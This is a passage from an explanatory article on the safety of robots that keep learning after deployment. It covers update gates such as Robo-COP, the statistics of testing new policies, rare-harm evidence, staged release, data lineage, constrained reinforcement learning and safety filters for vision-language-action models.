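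These results don't show that robots would collapse as quickly. Lin used a basic algorithm that is less stable than the methods in RECAP or the AgiBot fleet, and neither of those showed such a fall in its published runs. But VLAs can break down in training. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that applying a standard reinforcement-learning update to expert recordings made the loss explode within 1,000 updates. Treating every expert action as equally good, which amounts to plain imitation, stabilised the training. This may be a practical reason why RECAP treats all corrections as good, even if some are clumsy.

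### Breaking the loops

Mixing in old data can limit narrowing. If half of each training set in the grasp example comes from the original 60:40 mixture, B settles at about 37% instead of heading towards zero, and if a tenth does, B settles at about 22%. When *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) trains a policy on its own successes, it adds 10% of the policy's original training data to the new recordings, mainly to limit forgetting. It also collects those successes in deliberately varied scenes so that the recordings don't all show the same behaviour. Old data can't help with objects it never included, and it doesn't correct wrong labels in the new data.

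Imitating only successes discards the information in failed attempts. By the twentieth round of the grasp example, a robot that meets ten slippers will fail with A on about nine of them. A critic trained on those failures can learn that A doesn't work on slippers, even when no recording shows B succeeding. The policy still has to find something better, and FAR did worse than plain retries when it learned only what to avoid. Learning from failures also depends on recognising them, so it doesn't prevent crushed toes that the judge accepts.

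That requires a check on outcomes that doesn't depend on the judge. The library catalogue provided one for the robot that read book labels. A packing company could open a sample of boxes or link customer returns to recorded episodes, as long as the sample included plenty of unfamiliar items. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, mostly on language models, and concludes that systems improve more when their checking signal is stronger. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a model's assessment of its own work lowest.

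Human checks can also repair a judge. When progress stalled, Zhou and colleagues had experts review cases where the judge was uncertain or inconsistent, and used the disagreements to rewrite its scoring rules. The judge's correlation with human scores on the hard cases rose from 0.07 to 0.74. On a separate, fixed evaluation, the driving model scored 60.6 at the start, 67.3 after training with the first judge and 71.6 after training with the third. The experts reviewed only 612 scenarios over the first two rounds of repair, but they had to repeat the process as the model's failures changed.

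### Deliberate bias and a frozen fallback

As a policy improves, ordinary practice produces fewer examples of its remaining failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore bias their data on purpose and then correct for the bias. Their *criticality model* learns from past attempts to predict which situations are likely to end in failure, and the system collects more data from those situations.

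To stop rare situations from dominating the training, the system chooses each example from the collected data with a probability proportional to

w(s) = P(s)/q(s),

where P(s) is how often situation s occurs in the intended mixture and q(s) is how often the system selected it. If glossy boxes make up 1% of the work but 20% of the collected data, each glossy example gets a weight of 0.05 and each ordinary one about 1.24. The policy then trains on roughly the right proportions but on a greater variety of glossy boxes.

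Training produces a specialist policy for difficult situations. The original policy stays frozen, and a switch chooses between the two according to the predicted risk. In the three experiments that used imitation, the robot's failures trained only the criticality model. The specialist learned from expert demonstrations, so it could not copy the robot's own mistakes.

The table gives failure rates. "Random data" means further training on situations chosen without the criticality model.

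| Task | Frozen policy | Random data | Random data, with switch | Criticality model, with switch | Reduction from frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking (simulated, per 10,000) | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.38 | 1.47 | 59% |
| Stacking and peg insertion (simulated) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 64% |
| LIBERO (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 1.40% | 25% |
| RoboTwin, two-armed tasks (simulated) | 14.40% | 20.70% | 14.00% | 13.30% | 8% |
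| Picking and placing a banana (real robot) | 11.15% | 18.05% | 8.53% | 3.72% | 67% |

For stacking and peg insertion, a little of the reduction comes from extra rounds of training. With the same number of rounds as the random-data policy, the reduction was 60%. For walking, the reduction was 31% after three rounds and hardly changed after three more. Nearly all the rest of the walking reduction came from adjusting the risk level at which the switch brings in the specialist, without further training. The real-robot figure is only a rough estimate, because its 50 trials are weighted so unequally that they carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The improvements on LIBERO and RoboTwin are small. On RoboTwin, the system fixed 19 failures in 1,000 episodes and caused 8 new ones.

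The frozen fallback seems to matter as much as the reweighting. Without the switch, the specialist failed more often than the frozen policy on both LIBERO (2.13% against 1.87%) and RoboTwin (16.30% against 14.40%). Training on random data left the RoboTwin and banana policies considerably worse than they were without further training. But the switch on LIBERO and RoboTwin uses the simulator's exact state, which a working robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

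The correction also requires knowing q(s). He and colleagues know it because their own software selects the situations. A warehouse could record how often its policy tries each grasp and make a similar correction, but only for grasps the robot still uses. Nobody records the chance that a supervisor will notice a crushed toe, so engineers can't weight the data to correct for the ones that go unnoticed.

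## How can an update be tested before robots rely on it?

In experiments by He and colleagues, further training on randomly chosen situations made two policies worse. A new checkpoint therefore shouldn't replace the old one just because it has learned from more data. An *update gate* is a test that a new checkpoint has to pass before it replaces the one in use. Wang and colleagues describe no such gate for the AgiBot fleet, whose robots receive new weights every 50 training steps.

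### Robo-COP: a trial with the old policy in reserve

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system from Stanford and Nvidia that includes an update gate. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, runs the robot by writing short programs. Each program can call a VLA (π0.5) or a scripted movement, such as bringing the gripper to an object. After every episode, a model updates a written memory with notes on what worked and what failed.

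Robo-COP updates the VLA in four steps:

1. Software divides each episode into short skills, such as picking up a coffee cup. A text judge reads the program and its output, and a video judge looks at six frames. If both accept a skill, it goes into the training data, even if the rest of the episode failed.
2. Once at least 30 episodes contain usable skills, a language model reviews recent failures and answers "train" or "wait". If it answers "train", it also names up to four skills that the update should improve. The computer then fine-tunes the original pretrained checkpoint on all the skills collected so far.
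3. The robot tries the candidate during its normal work, for up to 25 episodes in simulation or 10 on hardware. If the candidate fails at a skill, the old policy or a scripted movement takes over.
4. Robo-COP adopts the candidate or goes back to the old policy.

To adopt a candidate, Robo-COP first compares success on whole tasks. If b is the recent success rate with the old policy and s is the rate during the trial, it requires

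s ≥ b − 0.1.

It allows the same 10-point margin on skills that earlier updates improved, if the robot has called the candidate for those skills at least five times. A language model must also read the record of each call and confirm that the candidate performed the target skills, because the old policy can complete a task after the candidate has failed.

The written memory needs an update too. It may contain a note against using the VLA to grasp a red block because the old policy kept dropping it. If the robot followed that note, it would never discover that the new policy can grasp the block. Robo-COP therefore marks such notes as unverified after each decision.

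Gemini 3.8 Flash writes the programs, decides when to train and reviews the candidates. If it can't recognise a crushed shoe, a candidate that crushes shoes may pass review.

### Results with and without the gate

Zhang and colleagues ran 100 deployment episodes on each of ten simulated tasks, then tested the result on 50 held-out starting arrangements. They compared Robo-COP with two systems that used the same kind of orchestration and memory. One kept its policy frozen, while the other trained after every 30 episodes and used each new checkpoint without testing it first. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the held-out arrangements.

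| Task | Robo-COP's decisions | Frozen policy | Scheduled, untested updates | Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bananas in a bin | No training | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Take bananas out of a bin | Adopted | 90 | 88 | 72 |
| Fill an empty bin | No training | 90 | 82 | 80 |
| Sort blocks | Adopted | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Return a misplaced object | Rejected, then adopted | 92 | 50 | 86 |
| Recycle cups from clutter | Adopted twice | 34 | 38 | 66 |
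| Sort recycling | Rejected, then adopted | 30 | 58 | 50 |
| Restack a can | Rejected twice | 32 | 26 | 62 |
| Pick out the biggest fruit | Rejected, then adopted | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| Put all fruit except the orange in a bowl | No training | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Average | 5 of 12 candidates rejected | 64.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 |

Scheduled training without a gate gained almost nothing on average. Robo-COP did eight points better, but it both used a gate and chose when to train, and no comparison separated the effects of the two.

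The frozen policy did better than Robo-COP on five tasks, including three where Robo-COP had adopted an update. On the task of taking bananas out of a bin, the frozen system succeeded in 45 of 50 tests and Robo-COP in 36. Either the gate let a worse policy through or the two systems had collected different advice in their memories.

Block sorting accounts for more than half of Robo-COP's average gain over the frozen policy. The frozen system scored only 6% on this task in the tests, although it had succeeded in 61% of its deployment episodes. Zhang and colleagues note that all three systems got worse at the task late in deployment, and that the tests used the memory saved at the end. The frozen system's low score may therefore be due more to the notes in its memory than to its weights.

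In the can-restacking task, Robo-COP rejected both candidate updates, so it ended with the same weights as the frozen system. It still scored 62%, compared with 32% for the frozen system, so two runs can differ by 30 points without any update. Robo-COP's average gain was 11.3 points on the six tasks where it adopted an update and 5.5 points on the other four. Excluding block sorting, the average gain on the tasks with an adopted update was 2.8 points. With one run per task, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the updates helped.

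Zhang and colleagues also tested three tasks on a physical robot, with 50 learning episodes and 20 test episodes for each task. In one, the robot had to move a pot's lid to a towel and the pot's contents to a plate. Robo-COP adopted an update for this task and succeeded in 70% of tests, compared with 35% for the frozen system. On the second task, Robo-COP rejected the candidate update, and both systems succeeded 40% of the time. On the third, it never triggered training, and both systems also had a 40% success rate. When the researchers forced an update on the third task and used it without testing it first, the success rate was 20%.

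### How little a short trial can show

The 20% and 40% scores correspond to 4 and 8 successes out of 20. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 30% of the time. The rise from 7 to 14 successes on the pot task is stronger evidence, but a gap that large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time.

A trial of 10 episodes is less reliable still. For a system that normally succeeds 80% of the time, Robo-COP's task-level check would require seven successes in ten. An update that lowered the success rate to 60% would still pass 38% of the time. With 25 episodes, the check would require 18 successes, and the same update would pass 15% of the time. An update that lowered success from 90% to 85% would pass the 25-episode check 84% of the time, compared with 97% for an unchanged policy. The skill checks might catch some of the worse updates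 that pass the task-level check, but these figures assume that b is known exactly, whereas Robo-COP estimates it from at most 30 episodes.

Even a perfect score in a small test leaves a lot of doubt about how reliable an update is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is probably above 83.2%.

For a comparison between two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes needed per policy is roughly

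n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 680. Testing both policies at four minutes per episode would take about 91 robot-hours, or just under six hours for a fleet of 16. The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many episodes.

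Careful design can reduce the number of episodes needed. If both policies face the same starting arrangements, neither gets harder ones by chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, estimates that 57 pairs of episodes matched this way are enough to detect a 20-point difference. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator used an overlaid image to line up each scene and didn't know which policy was running. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) scores episodes in more detail than pass or fail, so each one provides more information.

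All these calculations treat episodes as independent, which they often aren't. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, jobs within one run depend on the state left by earlier jobs. If a robot knocks a shelf crooked in its third job, the next 20 may all fail. Counting those as 20 separate failures would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Rare harms and outdated evidence

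Rare harms need far more testing than ordinary failures. If n episodes pass without harm, the *rule of three* puts the harm rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It comes from finding the rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a policy causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 test episodes without harm. At four minutes each, that is 2,000 robot-hours, or just over five days of continuous work for 16 robots. If harm occurs once during the test, the total needed rises to about 47,000 episodes.

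The 30,000 episodes are evidence about the checkpoint that produced them. Suppose a fleet instead runs 1,000 episodes on each of 30 successive checkpoints. The first 29 never cause harm, but the current one causes harm in one episode per 1,000 on average, ten times the limit. It still has a 37% chance of completing its 1,000 episodes without harm. If it does, the fleet will have completed all 30,000 without harm, and anyone who pools them will conclude that the robots are safe enough.

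The more similarly the old and new checkpoints behave, the more of the old evidence still applies. After a small update, the overall success rate probably stays about the same. A skill such as stopping for a person's hand is less certain, because a policy can lose it without any visible effect on ordinary work. Repeating the full test after every update would make weekly updates very expensive, and a legal duty to retest could add to the cost.

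### When repeated tests let bad updates through

If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless updates and engineers submit 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Makers that retrain often will therefore get some false passes unless they make each test stricter.

A similar problem arises if engineers check the results every few episodes and stop as soon as the new policy is ahead, because each check is another opportunity for it to be ahead by chance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials to an inconclusive test invalidates its error rate. They propose a sequential test that allows for repeated checks. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests and is inconclusive if the evidence remains weak.

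Even accurate tests can allow a slow decline if each new policy only has to be "not much worse" than the last. If a test tolerates a loss of two points, ten updates can lower performance by 20 points without any of them failing. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with diagnostic software. Each new version lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated between versions, so both were 1.25 points lower after every two updates. A rule that compared each version only with the last approved one consistently allowed quality to decline.

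Their remedy is to compare each new version with all earlier approved versions and limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period. This prevented the decline in the simulation without blocking many good updates. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such limits hold only if the data keep coming from the same source under the same conditions. A warehouse that sells boots in winter and sandals in summer doesn't meet that requirement.

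Robo-COP partly protects against bio-creep by retraining from the pretrained checkpoint, requiring confirmation of the target skills and making at most three training attempts per task. However, it takes b from the policy currently in use, so the task-level check alone would let three adopted updates lower success by 10 points each.

### AgenticRobotics: few false passes, but poor choices

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) presents AgenticRobotics, in which language models manage the training and testing of robot policies without a person. Yu tested it only in simulation. After 100 test episodes, AgenticRobotics' stricter gate promotes a new policy outright only if its measured success rate is at least 12 percentage points above the best so far. Smaller gains need a second test on matched episodes.

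When Yu replayed the choice among a series of saved checkpoints, the 12-point gate made about one false promotion per 1,000 runs, compared with 5 to 21 for the earlier gate, which had an 8-point margin. The rate was probably low partly because most later checkpoints in the series were real improvements. In a separate simulation where the old and new policies were equally good, the 12-point gate promoted the new one 4.9% of the time.

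That simulation also shows the cost of repeated looks. A standard paired test gave a false promotion 16% of the time when the computer checked it after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. Yu compared it with a method that treats each matched pair of episodes as a bet on the new policy. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1 and after n pairs is

W = (1 + λd₁) × (1 + λd₂) × … × (1 + λd_n),

where d is 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Engineers can therefore look after every pair. With λ = 0.2, the new policy would reach 20 after 17 wins without a loss. In Yu's simulation, a method of this type made false promotions 0.3% of the time and detected a real 8-point improvement 61% of the time. The 12-point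 rule, with its single look, detected it 31% of the time.

The guarantee depends on testing the old and new policies under matched conditions. When Yu gave each policy its own random advantage or disadvantage, as might happen if the robots tested them on different days, false promotions rose to between 12% and 51%, depending on the method. Robo-COP compares its candidate with the old policy's earlier episodes, so a change in the work between the two periods could also cause false promotions.

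Yu also found that every selection method based on measurements chose worse policies than taking the final checkpoint. Each method used results on five tasks to choose among eight checkpoints from one training run, and Yu scored the chosen checkpoint on five other tasks. The final checkpoint succeeded 60.0% of the time, and the checkpoints chosen by measurement scored 5.6 to 10.0 percentage points lower. Different checkpoints were best on the two sets of tasks, so a high score on one set poorly predicted the score on the other. The gate with the 12-point margin did worst, possibly because a strict gate also rejects many real improvements.

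Yu cautions that the final checkpoint has an advantage when a run keeps improving. A gate would probably do better in a run that declines late, much as early stopping helped Lin's language model. Even so, a gate can be very good at blocking bad updates without being good at picking the best policy. If most updates are improvements, it may lose more successes by rejecting good updates than it gains by blocking bad ones.

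When a policy is chosen for its high test score, that score is also likely to be too high. In another of Yu's experiments, the best policy had scored 63% in 100 episodes, and later attempts to beat it failed. Over 1,200 further episodes, it averaged 56.5%. The highest of 27 noisy test results probably benefited from luck, by 9.8 points on average according to Yu's calculation. To find out how well a chosen policy works, engineers have to test it again on new episodes.

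### Testing a new policy on old recordings

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, show how to test a policy before it runs at all. Their method uses recordings from the old policy and gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For an episode with T decisions, the weight is

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)].

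If R is the episode's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average of w × R estimates how well the new policy would do. The computer then calculates a lower limit for that average and accepts the new policy only if the limit is at least as high as a required score, such as the old policy's performance. The engineers choose δ, the chance they will tolerate of accepting a policy that is actually below that score.

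Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. Testing many candidates on the same recordings would raise the chance of accepting a bad one. Repeating the process over later rounds also raises that chance. Their paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing.

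In a simulation where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the method found an improvement after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with a better way of choosing candidates. Versions that rely on approximations needed as few as 50. Bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the limit set by δ was 5%.

The guarantee becomes much less useful when the new policy acts differently from the old one. If the old policy chose equally between two movements at every decision, and the new one chooses the better movement 60% of the time, each ratio in w is 1.2 or 0.8. The square of the ratio averages 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. As a rule of thumb, n old episodes contain as much information as n/1.04^T episodes with the new policy, where T is the number of decisions per episode. With 10 decisions, two-thirds of the information remains. With 180 decisions,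 as in a short shoe-packing job, 1,000 old episodes contain less information than one new episode, because nearly all the weight falls on the few that happen to match the new policy's choices.

If the new policy changed the split only from 50:50 to 51:49, about 93% of the information would remain even after 180 decisions. Old recordings can therefore be used to test small changes, but learning a new way to pick up shoes requires a larger one. If the old policy never gripped a shoe by the laces, no recording can show what would happen if the robot did. The method then underestimates the new policy, which will probably fail the test. This is safe, but it prevents the robot from learning the new grip.

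One alternative is to change the policy only where recordings are plentiful. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps the old policy's probability for any action with too little data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a test like that of Thomas and colleagues to cars, adopting a candidate policy only when the lower limit on the candidate's performance exceeds the estimate for the current policy.

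These methods would be hard to apply to a VLA because they need the probability of each recorded action. That probability is difficult to calculate for a policy that produces movements by refining random noise, and it is unknown for a human correction. The methods also assume that future work will resemble past work, and any mistakes in the recorded rewards carry over into their results.

### Simulation, silent running and staged release

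*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends introducing a new policy in stages that gradually increase what it can affect: tests on held-out recordings, stress tests in a simulator, silent running, limited release and finally full release.

Mistakes do the least damage in simulation. Engineers can run thousands of episodes overnight, and put a person's hand in the box in as many as they like, without hurting anyone. But a simulator can reveal only problems that its makers have modelled. If the simulated shoes are rigid, for example, the test can't show that the robot would crush real ones. Snyder and colleagues consider simulators valuable but real-world evaluation indispensable. Simulated results can also vary more than engineers expect. When Yu repeated 100 simulated episodes with the same weights and starting states, 22 had a different outcome.

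In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the old policy controls the robot while the new policy receives the live camera images and a computer records what the new policy would have done. This tests the new policy on real boxes and lighting at no physical risk. It can reveal that the new policy would swing an arm too fast or reach for the wrong shoe. But it can't show where the new policy's actions would lead. If the new policy would have tipped a shoe over, the shoe stays upright because the old policy moved the arm, so engineers never see whether the new policy could recover.

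Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured the effect of such stages on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment with 15 random starting points. Some upgrades were deliberately faulty, for example by asking for wider permissions or making it harder to recover from errors. Installing every upgrade gave a success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of installations were unsafe. With the full series of checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no installation was unsafe. Silent running revealed 40% of the regressions, which isolated tests had missed. These percentages depend on which faults Qin and colleagues included, so they are weak evidence of how often real updates would go wrong.

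*Staged release* gives the new policy to a few robots first. It helps most when faults take time to discover. Suppose a new policy crushes 1% of shoes, and the company finds out only when customers return them a week later. A robot that packs 120 boxes a day will have crushed about eight shoes by then, and a fleet of 16 will have crushed more than 130. If someone noticed the first crushed shoe immediately and stopped the release, the damage would be about the same on average with one robot as with 16, but the single robot would take longer to reveal the fault.

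Staged release doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed to rule out rare harms. If one robot handles 120 boxes in a day, that day has about a 1% chance of revealing a harm that happens once in 10,000 boxes.

Every stage depends on being able to restore the old version, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing rollback before full release. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where an upgrade began to go wrong after installation. Rollback restores the old weights but doesn't undo physical effects, such as a broken glass or a box that has already left the warehouse.

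### Tracing a fault to its data

A rollback also leaves the bad policy's recordings in storage, where they can end up in the next training set. To remove them, engineers have to know which policy produced each episode and which later policies trained on it. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents a system that keeps this record:

- For each episode, it stores the video, the review of what happened, and the reason for using or rejecting the episode.
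- Before training, it locks the list of chosen episodes and stores a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
- After training, it links the new checkpoint to that list, to the checkpoint it came from and to the version of the training code.
- Before release, it creates a ticket with the test results, a recommendation to deploy, wait, roll back or collect more data, and the version to restore if something goes wrong.

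If customers report crushed shoes, an engineer can find every episode used to train the current checkpoint, then identify other checkpoints trained on the same episodes.

RoboLineage uses AI models for most of its reviewing. An evaluation compared their decisions with those of experts on 500 episodes from 25 tasks. The models agreed with the experts on whether and how to use 96.4% of the episodes. They let about 2% of the episodes that experts had rejected into the main training data, compared with 16% for a model that only watched the video. Policies trained on the system's selection succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for those trained on the experts' selection. Excluding data collection, the work for a batch of 30 episodes fell from about 90 minutes to 14.

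The researchers did not measure how much the locked lists and release tickets contribute on their own, or test the system on a fleet. The results show that careful records can be kept without slowing training much, but they do not show that these records prevent bad releases.

Engineers also can't tell from the list of training episodes which ones taught the robot to crush shoes. To narrow the search, Agia uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's successes and failures. Engineers could then remove the most harmful demonstrations and retrain. The new checkpoint would have to go through the gate again, because removing data also changes the policy.

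## What limits physical harm while a robot is learning?

No practical amount of testing can rule out rare harms, so a robot that learns on the job also needs limits on what it can physically do. The reward it learns from seldom includes such limits. The AgiBot fleet's policy earned a reward only for finishing a task, and a larger one for finishing sooner. After training, it finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster than the imitation policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries, but the same reward would also have rewarded swinging an arm faster past a bystander. They acknowledge that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety".

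*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both task success and safety for 24 policies in simulation. It checked every episode against up to eight limits, such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 5 mm of movement for an object the robot should leave alone. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18 to 28% of their episodes broke at least one limit. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one.

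More successful policies weren't necessarily safer. Five of the kitchen policies were tested from the same starting conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of episodes within the limits stayed between 49% and 52%. The share within the limits depends on how the limits are set, and 5 mm is strict. The scenes also contained no people.

Safety labels can teach a policy to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, which success labels can't do because an ordinary success judge gives both a 1. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. On the tasks it had practised, the share of episodes within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

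### A budget for harm

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives training a limit on harm as well as a reward to increase. Each unsafe event has a cost c, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ b,

where E is the average over episodes, γ discounts later events and b is the budget. In practice, the computer subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under.

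*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a simulated robot to find and fetch objects around a home. Across three kinds of task, the robot averaged 84% fewer safety violations than with a reinforcement-learning method that set no limit on them, and its success rate was two to four percentage points higher. On the hardest task, violations fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per episode, which is still too many for a robot to be ready for a home.

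The budget limits the average cost per episode, so it permits some violations. A budget of 0.1 allows a light bump with a cost of 1 in every tenth episode, or an accident with a cost of 100 in every thousandth. Sixteen robots that take four minutes per episode complete 240 episodes an hour, so they could have 24 light bumps an hour and stay within budget.

The budget also applies to the policy that training is meant to reach, not to the attempts along the way. A policy that learns by trial and error usually has some collisions before it learns to avoid them. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration as a weakness of methods that learn this way without a model of the world. It trains the policy on episodes that a video model predicts, so collisions during practice are simulated.

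Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment still to come. If ℓ(s) is a safety margin that turns negative when something goes wrong, the value of a situation s is, apart from a discount,

V(s) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(s_t)].

A robot arm rushing towards a glass can have a negative V before it touches anything, because no policy could stop it in time. When a critic estimates that the robot can still stay safe, ShieldVLA trains the policy only on the task. Otherwise, it trains the policy only on regaining safety. In a simulation where an arm had to reach past a cylinder, ShieldVLA's average cost was 3.5, compared with 13.4 for SafeVLA's method, and the arm reached its target without a violation in 45% of episodes rather than 34%. A positive estimate doesn't prove that the robot can stay safe, because the critic learns from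 a vision-language model's ratings of camera images and won't learn about hazards that model can't detect.

Both methods store cautious behaviour in the policy's weights, so a later update can erase it like any other skill unless engineers include the safety training in every update and retest the result.

### Checking every command

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function* h(x), a measure of how far the robot's state x is from danger. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge. The filter allows a command only if

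dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and has to stay at least 0.3 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.3. Moving at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.3).

With α = 2 per second and a distance of 0.8 m, the largest permitted speed is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 m/s. If the policy requests 1.5 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s. At 0.4 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 m the gripper has to stop. If the person instead walks towards the gripper at 1.2 m/s from 0.8 m away, the limit becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 m/s, so the gripper has to back away, and if a wall blocks it, no command satisfies the condition.

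The calculation doesn't depend on why the policy requested 1.5 m/s. The same limit therefore applies to an old policy, a new one or one that changes in the middle of a task. It does depend on the filter's model of the robot and on its measurement of d:

- Slowing down as the filter requires takes up to 2 m/s² of braking. If a heavy box reduces the available braking to 0.8 m/s², the gripper needs 0.625 m to stop from 1 m/s and ends up only 17.5 cm from the person.
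- If the camera places the person 10 cm too far away, the gripper stops at 20 cm instead of 30.
- If the camera misses the person, the filter applies no limit at all.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a filter for VLAs. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera images. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids and keeps them apart. The paper proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both completely. In simulation, the robot still collided in 31% of episodes, mostly because the system picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. AEGIS also doesn't protect the rest of the arm from collisions.

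*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the filter to cover the wrist and forearm and to track a moving obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests the type of filter AEGIS uses on a physical arm, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. The table shows the results with and without a filter. In simulation, moving the obstacle by more than a millimetre counted as a collision.

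| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, fixed obstacles (simulated) | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |
| Wrist and forearm guarded, moving obstacles (simulated) | 66% | 27% | 63% | 61% |
| Wrist and forearm guarded (real arm, contacts) | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 (real arm) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
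| Closing a drawer, π0.5 (real arm) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T (real arm) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Closing a drawer, GR00T (real arm) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A filter can improve success by stopping the robot from knocking over a carton that could then block its way. But AEGIS lowered success on the longest tasks from 54% to 46%, and π0.5 almost stopped completing its tasks on the real arm. The filter pushes the arm off the demonstrated path, into situations the policy wasn't trained to handle.

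Better perception would not remove every collision. In one set of tests with a moving obstacle, the collision rate was 46% without Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, 22% with it, and still 18% when the simulator gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position. The filter only approximates how each part of the arm will move, and it does not guard the elbow and upper arm. When no command satisfies all the filter's conditions, the software carries out the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection in what may be the most dangerous moments. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as a measured result rather than a guarantee.

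Varied training data can recover much of the lost success. Huang and colleagues replaced 150 repetitive demonstrations with 150 that took different routes to the goal. With the filter on, π0.5's success rose from 5% to 65% for the sponge and 75% for the drawer. Recordings from deployment might help in the same way, since they show the situations a robot ends up in when a filter is on.

Rewarding only task success could also teach the policy to rely on the filter. Suppose the policy commands the robot to move straight towards a person, but the filter diverts it and the robot completes the task. The attempt still receives a reward of 1, so the reward does nothing to discourage the original command. Counting each correction as a cost would discourage it, and is one way to combine a filter with constrained learning.

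### Switching to a simpler controller

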